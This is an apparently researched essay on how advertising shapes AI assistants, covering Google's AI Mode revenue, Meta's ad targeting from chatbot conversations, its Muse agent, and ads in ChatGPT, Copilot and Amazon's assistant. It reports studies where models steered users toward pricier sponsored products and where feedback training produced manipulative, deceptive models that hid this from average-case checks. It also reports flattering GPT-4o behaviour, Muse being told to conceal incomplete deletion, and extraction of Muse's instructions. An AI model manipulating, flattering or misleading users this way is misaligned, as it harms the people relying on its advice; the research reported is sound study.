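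Google's treatment of products that posed little threat to search advertising helps separate the two explanations. In May 2022 the company described an image generator, Imagen, but kept it from the public, citing misuse and social bias. OpenAI and Stability AI opened theirs to the public that summer. Image generators replace very few searches that carry ads, so Google's caution went beyond protecting search revenue. Google also published a language model, BERT, in 2018 and was using it to improve search rankings a year later. That fits the replacement effect, because BERT left the results page and its ads in place. It fits the reputational explanation equally well, because BERT generated no text, so it could not embarrass Google that way.

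Microsoft's conduct is harder to explain by concern for reputation alone. In 2016, it shut down a chatbot called Tay within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. Bing's chatbot later made factual errors in its launch demonstration and became hostile in some long conversations, but Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the service open. Because it had little search revenue, Microsoft could accept such embarrassment to gain market share.

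Cost is a third possible reason for Google's delay. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. That would have added up to a large expense across Google's trillions of searches, and a much smaller one for Bing, which handled far fewer.

Competition from ChatGPT made waiting riskier for Google, which could now lose searches and risked appearing to have fallen behind. Chatbots were still unreliable when Google announced Bard, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. The evidence supports the view that concern about accuracy helped cause the delay. Advertising plausibly contributed too, but the evidence for this is circumstantial, resting on Google's incentives and Nadella's view of them. No known internal document shows an executive refusing to release LaMDA in order to protect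 advertising.

### From AI Overviews to AI Mode

Google added generated answers to search in stages, opening an experiment to volunteers in May 2023 and launching AI Overviews across the US in May 2024. An AI Overview is a generated summary at the top of the ordinary results page, so the links and most of the ads stay where they were. Some early summaries were absurd, including advice to put glue on pizza. Google restricted the feature for certain kinds of query but did not withdraw it, which suggests it was much more willing to risk embarrassment than it had been with LaMDA.

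AI Mode goes further and replaces the results page with a conversation. Google began testing it in March 2025 and opened it to everyone in the US that May. Google had first released the version that disrupted its ads least, perhaps to protect its ad revenue, though concern about errors would also have been a reason to start small.

By then the outside threat had become more visible. On 7 May 2025 Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified in the antitrust case that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time, which he attributed to AI. Alphabet's shares dropped more than 7%. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Cue reported the decline under oath, but Apple had an interest in persuading the judge that competition was already arriving, because Google pays it billions of dollars a year to be Safari's default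 search engine. Google was already testing AI Mode when Cue testified, so his testimony cannot have prompted it.

AI Mode grew quickly. It had 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and more than a billion monthly users by May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users.

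For most of that time, the fear that AI answers would reduce advertising revenue looked wrong. Search revenue grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025 (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026), and growth then reached 19% (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026). In May 2025, Google said that searches with AI Overviews earned revenue at the same rate as the same searches without them, but it made no such claim about AI Mode.

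### What Google disclosed in October 2026

Search revenue growth slowed to 17% in the spring quarter of 2026 and 12% in the summer quarter, when revenue was about $1.6 billion less than analysts expected. On the earnings call on 28 October, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said the rapid spread of AI Mode had slowed search revenue growth because of its "lower monetization" (37 minutes into the call, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Ads In AI Mode Earning Less Than Traditional Search Ads*). Pichai said on the same call that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

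Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* points out that Schindler did not say what AI Mode's earnings were lower than, or by how much. The natural reading, which the French technology site Clubic also adopts, is that an AI Mode query earns less than an ordinary search. Schindler's admission was against Google's interest.

He also cited currency movements, which he put first, advertising cuts by some Asian retailers after the European Union ended a tax exemption for cheap imports, and the football World Cup, which had inflated spending in the spring. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow* estimates that currency explains only one or two of the five percentage points by which growth slowed. Its writer sells a service that measures companies' visibility in AI answers, and so benefits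 from interest in the subject, but the estimate is based on Alphabet's published figures for the whole company.

Growth in paid clicks fell from 13% in the spring to 8% in the summer, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google looks for ways to recoup billions invested in AI*. Revenue growth of 17% with 13% more clicks implies that the price per click rose about 3.5% in the spring, a little less than in the summer, so nearly all of the slowdown in revenue growth came from clicks. Exchange rates change the dollar value of a click but don't directly change how often people click. Currency could still be the largest single factor, as Schindler said, if prices would otherwise have risen much faster. The retailers, the World Cup and AI Mode could all have reduced the growth in clicks, but Alphabet doesn't publish figures that would show how much each contributed.

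The query figure is also hard to interpret because Google did not give the growth rate or define a query. If Google counts every turn of an AI Mode conversation, the total rises as conversations get longer, even if people are not looking up more things than before. In 2019, Gomes made much the same complaint about relying on query counts.

Alphabet's shares closed 12.6% lower on 29 October, their steepest one-day fall in more than 20 years, though negative free cash flow probably contributed too.

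### How many more queries would make up for it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google earns $1 from each of 100 ordinary searches, and 20 of them move to a format that earns 60% as much.

- Revenue after the move: 80 × $1 + 20 × $0.60 = $92.
- Average revenue per query: $0.92.
- Queries needed to earn $100 again: 100 ÷ 0.92 = 108.7.

Total queries must therefore grow by about 8.7% to keep revenue level, if the extra queries split 80:20 between the two formats as before. If all the extra queries arrive in the lower-earning format, each brings in 60 cents, and Google needs 13.3% more queries. If 40% of searches move instead of 20%, the required growth rises from 8.7% to 19%.

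The example assumes that every AI query replaces an ordinary search. Schindler says that most AI Mode queries are incremental, meaning that people would not have made them before. With the example's figures, each replaced search costs Google 40 cents and each new query adds 60 cents, so AI Mode raises revenue as long as fewer than 60% of its queries replace ordinary searches. More generally, the share of queries that replace ordinary searches must be smaller than AI Mode's revenue per query divided by ordinary search's. If Schindler is right that more than half are new, AI Mode raises revenue whenever it earns at least half as much per query as ordinary search.

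Total revenue can therefore rise even as earnings per query fall, and Google's results so far are consistent with both. But nobody outside Google can verify what share of queries are new. The searches that move to AI answers, such as product comparisons, may also earn more than average. An AI answer also costs more to produce, so profit could fall while revenue rises.

Pichai compared the change to the arrival of smartphones, when Google also worked on "the best Search user experience, followed by monetization". That precedent is encouraging for Google because its revenue grew strongly in the first quarter of 2012, as people moved to phones, even though its average price per click fell 12% from a year earlier. Paid clicks rose 39% over the same period. But phones still showed a list of results with ads at the top, and AI Mode removes that list.

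### Putting ads into AI Mode

Google is trying to close the gap in earnings while AI Mode keeps growing. On the day of the call, it announced ads in AI Mode in ten more countries, including Australia, Canada, India and Nigeria, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom to follow by the end of the year (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). The ads are labeled "Sponsored". In the US, Google is also introducing "multiturn" ads, which appear when a user asks follow-up questions. In the revenue formula, adding countries raises the share of queries with ads, and multiturn ads let Google sell more ads in longer conversations.

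In classic search, an advertiser chose keywords and Google showed the ad when someone searched for them. In AI Mode, Google can also match an ad to the context of both the question and the generated answer, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads*. Someone who asks how to make a small flat quieter might see an ad for curtains without having mentioned them. Advertisers who insist on exact keywords reach only people whose query is plainly commercial. To reach people asking exploratory questions, they have to let Google's software decide where to show their ads.

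Advertisers have little control over their ads in AI Mode. Existing search and shopping campaigns are eligible by default, and advertisers cannot opt out of AI Mode alone. Some ads come with an "AI explainer", a short text that Gemini writes from the user's query, the AI answer and public sources such as the advertiser's website. Advertisers cannot edit, approve or refuse it. Google also includes AI Mode's clicks and costs in its general reports without listing them separately, so advertisers cannot tell whether the new placements are worth the money.

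Without separate figures, advertisers and investors depend on what Google chooses to release. Shashi Thakur, who manages Google's search ads, wrote that people already click sponsored and unpaid product listings in AI Mode at similar rates. This comes from Google's internal US data for two weeks in August and September 2026. The data show that users do not avoid the ads, but do not include the comparison with ads on the ordinary results page that would explain the shortfall in revenue.

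Schindler described the approach as "prioritizing the user experience and engagement first, then scaling the formats", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. That order is common for new products, and it means that the version of AI Mode that reached a billion users carried far fewer ads than the one Google is now building.

In December 2025 Dan Taylor, a Google advertising executive, denied a report that ads were coming to the Gemini app in 2026 and said Google had no current plans for them. By late October 2026, TechCentral.ie reported, Google was exploring new ad formats within the app but had not launched them. An ad-free Gemini is the extreme case of the break-even calculation. If 20% of searches moved to a product that earned nothing, the remaining ordinary searches would have to grow by 25% to keep revenue level. Subscriptions cover some of the cost,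 but an app with a billion users is an obvious place for Google to seek revenue, as other developers have already found with their own assistants.

### What the antitrust remedy changed

Google also pays to receive queries. Evidence in the antitrust case showed that it spent $26.3 billion in 2021, almost 18% of that year's search revenue, to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he declined to force a sale of its Chrome browser or to ban the payments, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google.

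He did forbid exclusive contracts, and extended the ban to the Gemini app so that Google could not use its money to keep rivals out of the market for assistants as it had in search. He later limited default contracts to one year. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results to display.

The sharing has hardly begun. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, Mehta expressed concern at how slowly the preparations were going (Koenig 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November the technical committee overseeing the work told him that AI companies could receive Google's results without using them for "grounding", which means giving a model search results to base its answers on (Koenig 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). With that use blocked, a rival chatbot could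 presumably show Google's links but not write answers from them. The remedy would then help rivals more with the old results page than with the direct answers that most threaten Google's advertising.

Both sides have appealed and asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google wants the monopoly ruling overturned, while the states want a complete ban on payments for default placement, which they say let Google "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). A ban would save Google billions of dollars a year but make its supply of queries less secure. By Gilbert and Newbery's reasoning, Google would then have even less to gain from holding back an AI product to protect the old results page.

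## How advertising can change what an assistant says and remembers

A company can profit from an assistant by using what people tell it to choose the ads they see elsewhere. This doesn't have to change the assistant's answers, but it gives the company a reason to have the assistant remember more. The company can also sell ad space in or beside the answers, as Google does in AI Mode, or design the assistant to hold people's attention for as long as possible. Either approach can change what the assistant says.

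The evidence is uneven. Meta has published its rules for using conversations, and OpenAI has published its rules for ads in ChatGPT. The main doubt about these rules is whether the companies follow them. Evidence about attention comes from experiments, mostly with simulated users, and from an internal Meta document that Reuters obtained.

### Meta's use of conversations to choose ads

On 16 December 2025 Meta began using people's exchanges with its AI features to choose the posts and ads it shows them. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking with Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta may record an interest in hiking, as it would if that person had liked a hiking page, and may then show them hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI at the time.

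According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, the data covered by Facebook's revised policy include prompts, the assistant's responses, the actions people request and the feedback they give. They also include what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, including messages the user may have shared with them.

Meta said it does not show people ads based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Arielle Garcia of Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that Meta had found ways around broadly worded privacy promises before. She asked whether the company would still use sensitive conversations to train models or tailor the content of ads.

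MacRumors (2025) reported that the only way for users to keep their AI conversations out of Meta's ad targeting was to avoid Meta's AI altogether, because Meta offered no opt-out. People can adjust the ads they see, and Meta does not carry information from WhatsApp over to a person's other accounts unless the accounts are linked. This policy did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, though Meta hoped to extend it everywhere.

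EPIC, an American privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to suspend Meta's use of AI conversations for advertising. It argued that conversations reveal far more intimate things than browsing does. It also pointed out that Meta launched its generative AI features in September 2023 but did not disclose the advertising use until October 2025. By then, people had had two years to get used to confiding in the assistant.

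Meta's targeting policy makes a conversation more valuable to Meta when people mention what they like and what they plan to buy, but it does not require Meta AI to change how it answers a question about hiking. An expert quoted by Roytburg (2025) in *Fortune* predicted that Meta would next design bots that keep people talking. That was an opinion about Meta's incentives, and the policy is not evidence that Meta has acted on them.

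### Muse's memory and how Meta plans to earn from it

Meta treats Muse differently from Meta AI. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that the agent does not share conversations, or the data on the virtual computer where it runs, with Meta's advertising systems. The December 2025 policy therefore does not seem to cover what people tell Muse. But according to Meta's own documents, as reported by the news site Arab 48 (2026), Muse's activity on outside websites may indirectly affect the ads a user sees. One plausible reason is that many shops report visits to Meta so that they can advertise to the same people later. If Muse looks for boots at such a shop, Meta could learn of the user's interest without reading the conversation.

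For now, the protection of Muse data also depends on company policy. Arab 48 reports that Meta's rules restrict what its staff can see, but that the company can still access the data when it needs to support, secure or run the service. Meta has announced an encrypted version for later in 2026, in which only the user will hold the key. Unless the user opts out, Meta also trains models on Muse conversations after removing identifying details.

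Muse's internal instructions describe an hourly process that can create a page for every person in the user's life, including people who have never used Muse. Each page includes facts, shared history and ways to strengthen the relationship. The pages stay on that user's own virtual machine, not in one central file on everybody. Karan Joshi, an independent security researcher, obtained the instructions by asking the agent to copy out its own files, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, which cites a report in *WIRED*.

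Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise*, which relays an investigation by *TIME*, adds that Muse can infer a user's unstated goals and work out which prompts are most effective. Its instructions give the example of a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 pm. Agents can also share lessons about which kinds of nudge persuade people, with identities removed. Meta did not dispute the findings and said that memory makes Muse more helpful. That is reasonable if someone wants help keeping up an exercise plan, but the same knowledge would be just as useful for persuading that person to buy something.

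*TIME* also found that asking Muse to forget a fact does not necessarily delete the message that contained it, and that the instructions tell Muse not to point this out.

Muse currently carries no ads. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, Zuckerberg plans to charge businesses a fee on purchases made through the agent, alongside subscriptions. He expects Muse eventually to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American user. People spend an average of $200 per purchase with Muse. At a hypothetical 3% fee, Meta would earn $6 from an average purchase, so a person would have to make 50 purchases a year for Meta to earn $300.

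A fee on completed purchases creates a conflict of interest even without ads. Meta would earn more if Muse suggested buying a new washing machine than if it explained how to repair the old one. If only some merchants paid, Meta would also earn more when Muse chose those merchants. There is no evidence that Muse favours purchases or paying merchants, and the fees are still a plan.

Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* doubts that Meta will keep Muse separate from its advertising business for long. It notes that capital spending took 98% of Meta's operating cash flow in the spring quarter, and that advertising funds almost all of that spending. This gives Meta a stronger motive to use Muse's data for advertising, but Zuckerberg also has a motive to keep the two separate. Muse depends on access to people's email and shopping, and many would refuse it if they expected the contents to influence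 their ads.

### Ads in ChatGPT, Copilot and Amazon's assistant

OpenAI has published unusually detailed rules for ads in an assistant, which makes it a useful comparison with the platform companies. It began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October it offered them in 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*.

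OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes one system that writes the answer and a separate one that chooses an ad. The ad system uses the current conversation and the advertiser's text, landing page and targeting choices. If the user allows personalisation, it can also use past chats and memory. It ranks candidate ads by relevance, advertisers' bids and other factors, and places a labelled ad below the answer. OpenAI says that, by default, the model that writes the answer does not have access to the ad.

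OpenAI shows ads only to people on the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan. It does not show them to users it identifies as under 18, in temporary chats, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. A user who turns off personalisation still gets ads based on the current conversation. Free users can avoid ads if they accept fewer messages and features.

OpenAI has loosened some of its advertising rules as the business has grown. Southern (2026) counted four changes between March and August 2026 in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, the last of which admitted some health and finance advertisers. Since 30 October, OpenAI has also been able to rewrite an advertiser's headline and description to suit the conversation, sometimes in real time, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements*. The feature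 is on by default for advertisers who manage their own campaigns, and they don't have to approve each version. The ads still appear outside the assistant's answer.

Some advertisers can also promote a "Business Agent", a chatbot that talks to customers about the advertiser's products. OpenAI forbids ads that imitate ChatGPT's voice closely enough to mislead people. Even so, a user who opens a Business Agent switches from talking with ChatGPT to talking with the advertiser's sales software inside the same app.

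ChatGPT's product suggestions are a less clear case, because they appear in the answer and OpenAI does not count them as ads. In October 2026 OpenAI still stated in *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* that they were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". In November it replaced that sentence with one saying that product results are not ads and that the page explains how ChatGPT selects them. The listed factors include relevance, price and reviews, but not payment. AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* gives what it calls the cynical reading, that OpenAI is leaving room for marketing partners to influence recommendations. But the change proves only that OpenAI has withdrawn a promise, and its lawyers may simply have found the old sentence too broad.

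Microsoft put ads into its chatbot years before OpenAI did. When it revised the format for Copilot in 2024, it placed labelled ads below the answer and added what it called an "ad voice", a short generated passage explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. People who signed in with work accounts saw no ads. The ad voice involves the assistant more directly in selling than OpenAI's original format did, because the assistant introduces the product.

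Amazon's shopping assistant, launched as Rufus in 2024, can show sponsored products with text it generates to fit the conversation. In November 2025 Amazon added sponsored prompts, which are suggested questions attached to an ad. A shopper who taps one gets a generated answer about the advertiser's product. AdExchanger describes a newer Amazon product, "Conversational Briefs", as a way for brands to pay to affect relevant AI search outputs. If that is accurate, brands can pay to influence the answer itself as well as to appear beside it.

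| Assistant | Where ads appear | Who writes the words | Date of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, or on screen while it makes an image | The advertiser, or OpenAI's software using the advertiser's material | Late 2026 |
| Copilot | Below the answer | The advertiser, with a generated introduction | 2024 |
| Amazon's assistant | In the chat, and as suggested questions in ads | The advertiser, with generated text and answers | 2024–2025 |

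Amazon shoppers come to buy something and probably expect to be sold to. People ask ChatGPT and Copilot about many things besides shopping, so commercial influence there would be harder to spot and could do more damage.

### What models do when an operator favours a sponsor

Addison Wu and colleagues tested 23 models in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). In one task, the model acted as a travel assistant. The operator's instructions mentioned a sponsor, whose flight cost almost twice as much as a suitable alternative. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. In another task, the user had already chosen what to buy, and GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored option in 94% of cases.

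*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-tested the result on twelve models and found that users could stop the sponsored recommendations with a short request for a table. This takes little effort, but users have to suspect a problem before they would think to do it.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, measured how promotion by AI models affects people's choices. The 2,012 participants chose a book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or one of five leading models. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When the models were told to promote those books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% when the books were promoted in search results. Random choice would have produced about 20%, so promotion in search results had hardly any effect. Labelling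 the books as sponsored made no significant difference, and most participants did not notice that the model was steering them.

Explicit instructions produced the effects in both experiments. The experiments show how models and people behave once an operator decides to promote a sponsor, but not whether Microsoft, Google or OpenAI has given its assistant such instructions. *Ads for Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about earlier studies, in which the researchers wrote the ads and prompts themselves.

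*Ads for Agents* looks instead at ads already in circulation. It examines servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools such as databases and shops. It confirmed 101,363 server addresses and measured the ads in the results these tools return. A model reads such an ad as part of the information it requested. So even if an assistant's owner keeps its own advertising department away from the model, other companies' ads could still reach the model through tools. Similarly, Digiday reports that *Time* sells ads inside a simplified version of its pages made for AI agents to read. Nobody has yet shown how much such ads change what agents do.

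### Training a model to please

Developers often train assistants on human ratings, including those from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their apps. People tend to approve of answers that help or flatter them, so a model trained to win approval can learn to do both.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, presented in 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small open-weights models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy and travel booking. Some models became manipulative without being told to. One encouraged a simulated user recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine to get through the working week. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else, so a company that checked average behaviour could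 easily miss the manipulation.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou had models compete for simulated audiences. They trained two models of about eight billion parameters on the audience's preferences. In the headline results, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The 188.6% is a relative increase and could start from a low base. Like Williams and colleagues, El and Zou used small models and artificial audiences, so the strength of the effect may be quite different in a commercial assistant.

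On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days began withdrawing the update because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. ChatGPT had no ads at the time. Competition for users, or the need to keep subscribers, can therefore make a model too eager to please, and advertising adds to that pressure.

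### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

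Meta's standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let chatbots produce false information as long as the chatbots acknowledged that it was false. According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily the ones Meta preferred, so the standards set an outer limit and did not describe typical behaviour.

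Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role play with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and acknowledged that enforcement had been uneven. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to provide the updated document. Later that month, it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026, it announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters until it had built a new version of them.

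In a second article that August, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for being too cautious about digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the bots boring. Stronger evidence emerged in January 2026, when a New Mexico court released internal messages from the state's lawsuit against Meta. Reuters reported that, according to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted looser rules than his staff had proposed, though he also wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to mislead. The summary was written at the time, but by a colleague, and the state was trying to prove its case against Meta.

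The documents support the claim that Meta's management wanted more engaging bots and accepted looser limits to get them. The evidence linking this to advertising is weaker. Employees told Reuters that the standards reflected an emphasis on engagement, which an advertising company has an obvious reason to value. But Meta did not use AI conversations to target ads until December 2025, well after it had approved the standards. Character.AI also offered romantic companions and faced lawsuits from parents, though it had no comparable advertising business. Competition for young users would explain both companies' choices at least as well.

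### What advertising pays for

Most people who use assistants do not pay for them. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that ads help fund fast and reliable free access, and that free users would get less without them. Free users who choose its ad-free option get fewer messages and may lose image generation and in-depth research. For someone who cannot afford a subscription, a more capable assistant with a labelled ad below the answer may well be better than a more limited one without ads.

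OpenAI also points out that people often use ChatGPT while comparing options, when a relevant ad can help them. This is plausible when the ad is for a good but little-known product from a small company. But advertisers' bids also affect which ad a user sees, so it may not be for the most suitable product.

Subscriptions can also reward flattery, because a subscriber who enjoys being flattered may be more likely to renew. Advertising adds a third party that pays to influence the user's choice, and a wall between ads and answers is supposed to stop that influence. OpenAI has also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, which addresses the incentive to flatter.

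A company has good commercial reasons to keep advertising separate from its assistant's answers. If users discovered that sponsors had bought the assistant's recommendations, they might stop relying on any of its answers. But this risk protects users only if they can notice the influence, and most participants in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues did not notice the steering.

### Whether outsiders can check the wall

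Researchers can test some promises about data without the company's help. They could set up pairs of similar accounts, mention an unusual hobby to Muse from one account in each pair, and compare the ads on Facebook. *Ads for Agents* notes that earlier researchers used retargeted ads in a similar way to learn how ad exchanges share user data. Anyone running the Muse test would have to stop Muse from visiting websites about the hobby, because Meta admits that such visits may affect ads indirectly. A clear difference between the accounts would be strong evidence that Meta had broken its promise. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that Meta had kept its promise, since it could use the data in ways too subtle for the test to detect.

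Answers are harder to test because they vary so much. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 responses to product questions and found that repeating a question often changed the recommended products. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. These results count against the idea that the company most dependent on advertising will have the assistant that most often states such preferences, though the study did not measure whether payments influenced the recommendations.

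Suppose an assistant recommends a certain brand in 20% of its answers, and a hidden preference for advertisers would raise that to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,100 answers with the preference and 1,100 without it. Collecting that many is feasible, but it is hard to obtain answers that are certain to be free of the preference.

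ChatGPT offers free accounts an ad-free option, so a researcher could ask the same questions with and without ads and compare the answers. The comparison would miss any sponsor influence that had entered through the model's training or product data, because both sets of answers would contain it. An advertiser could instead start and stop its campaigns at random and see whether ChatGPT recommended its products more often while they ran. OpenAI might object to this experiment because its *Advertising Terms* forbid advertisers to reverse engineer the advertising systems.

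Auditors have to test the consumer app, because automated tests through a developer interface can produce different results. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the websites ChatGPT cited through its developer interface overlapped by only 12% on average with those it cited in the consumer app. For Gemini, the overlap was 14.8%. Testing the app is slower than automated testing and easier for a company to block.

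Instructions extracted from an assistant, such as those Joshi obtained from Muse, can show that it was told to favour a sponsor, but finding out what the developer rewarded during training requires access to the company's records. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposed regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align models.

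A 2020 FTC order forbids Meta to misrepresent how it protects users' information and requires an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years. Meta could therefore face legal penalties if it made a false statement about sharing Muse conversations with its ad systems. The order covers privacy, so it does not require the assessor to check whether a merchant's fee influenced which hotel Muse recommended.

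## Which models are released, to whom and in what form

The number of people who can get a free assistant, and the quality of the model they get, depend partly on whether the company earns enough per user to cover the cost of serving them. Meta publishes enough figures for a rough estimate.

### What a free user can cost

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion between July and September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. Meta says an average of 3.64 billion people a day used its apps in September.

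$63.06 billion ÷ 92 days ÷ 3.64 billion people = about $0.19 per person per day

Suppose a free assistant cost 5 cents a day for each of these people, which is an assumption, not a Meta figure. That would equal about a quarter of Meta's advertising revenue and nearly three-quarters of its operating profit before its legal charge. That profit was just under 7 cents per person per day.

The prices developers pay for models give some idea of whether 5 cents is realistic. According to Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse*, developers pay $1.25 for every million tokens that Muse Spark reads and $4.25 for every million it writes. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, they pay $10 and $50. The table applies these prices to two invented patterns of use: a person having a short chat, and an agent that keeps rereading messages and files through the day, as Muse does when it updates its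 notes every hour.

| Daily use | At Muse Spark's price | At GPT-6 Astra's price |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat (10,000 tokens in, 3,000 out) | 2.5 cents | 25 cents |
| Background agent (500,000 tokens in, 20,000 out) | 71 cents | $6.00 |

Meta's costs are probably lower than list prices, which usually include a profit margin, and a company can save computation when it processes the same text again. The differences are still large enough to matter. Advertising could pay for a daily chat on Muse Spark, but the same chat on Astra would cost more than Meta earns from an average person, as would the agent on either model.

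This helps explain why Meta built Muse on models below the frontier. Big Technology's writer had expected that choice to count against Muse, but changed his mind when he found the app worked quite well. If a cheaper model does the job, Meta didn't have to choose between cost and quality, and had little reason to wait for a better model.

The 19-cent average covers countries with very different revenue per user. Meta's apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user, and even $300 a year is 82 cents a day. Muse launched first in the United States and Canada, where it has reached 10 million users, and Zuckerberg said its computing requirements would slow its spread to other countries, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. A shortage of computing power explains why Meta couldn't launch everywhere at once, but not why it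 chose those two countries. Higher revenue per user and looser privacy law than Europe's are both plausible reasons.

Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, has promised a more than tenfold efficiency gain for the next year, but she still expects total serving costs to rise. A tenfold gain would let Meta serve ten times as much use of Muse for the same money. So if her two forecasts cover the same period, and most of the extra cost comes from Muse, she expects use of Muse to grow more than tenfold.

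The promised gain is ambitious but not outlandish. In *The price of AI is crashing*, Martindale (2026) describes how AI prices have fallen faster than those of computing power, DNA sequencing and lithium batteries. Whether the gain would be enough depends on how many people use Muse and how much they use it. Muse had fewer than 1 million daily users in late September, according to Big Technology. At 71 cents a day each, a million users would cost about $65 million a quarter, which is negligible for Meta. A billion daily users would cost $65 billion a quarter, slightly more than all of Meta's advertising revenue. A tenfold improvement would cut that to $6.5 billion, a large expense but one Meta could afford.

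### Who gets the chips

A company that can afford to serve more people may still not have enough chips to do so. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Sevilla (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. The full cost of answering a free user therefore includes the revenue the same chip could have earned by ranking advertisements or serving a paying cloud customer.

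Chip rents give a measure of that cost. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 advanced Nvidia chips, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, a blog post that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in two hours as an experiment. That is about $8,200 a month per chip, roughly twice what short-term renters pay. A company that could rent out its chips at that price gives up that much each month for each one it uses for a free assistant.

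At Meta, ad ranking is the easiest use to justify. TheWrap reports that better advertising models and AI analysis of users contributed to an 8.3% increase in clicks on Facebook ads and a 15.7% increase in conversions, which are purchases or other actions that follow an ad. A 1% increase in advertising revenue would bring Meta about $630 million a quarter, enough to rent more than 25,000 chips at the price Google pays.

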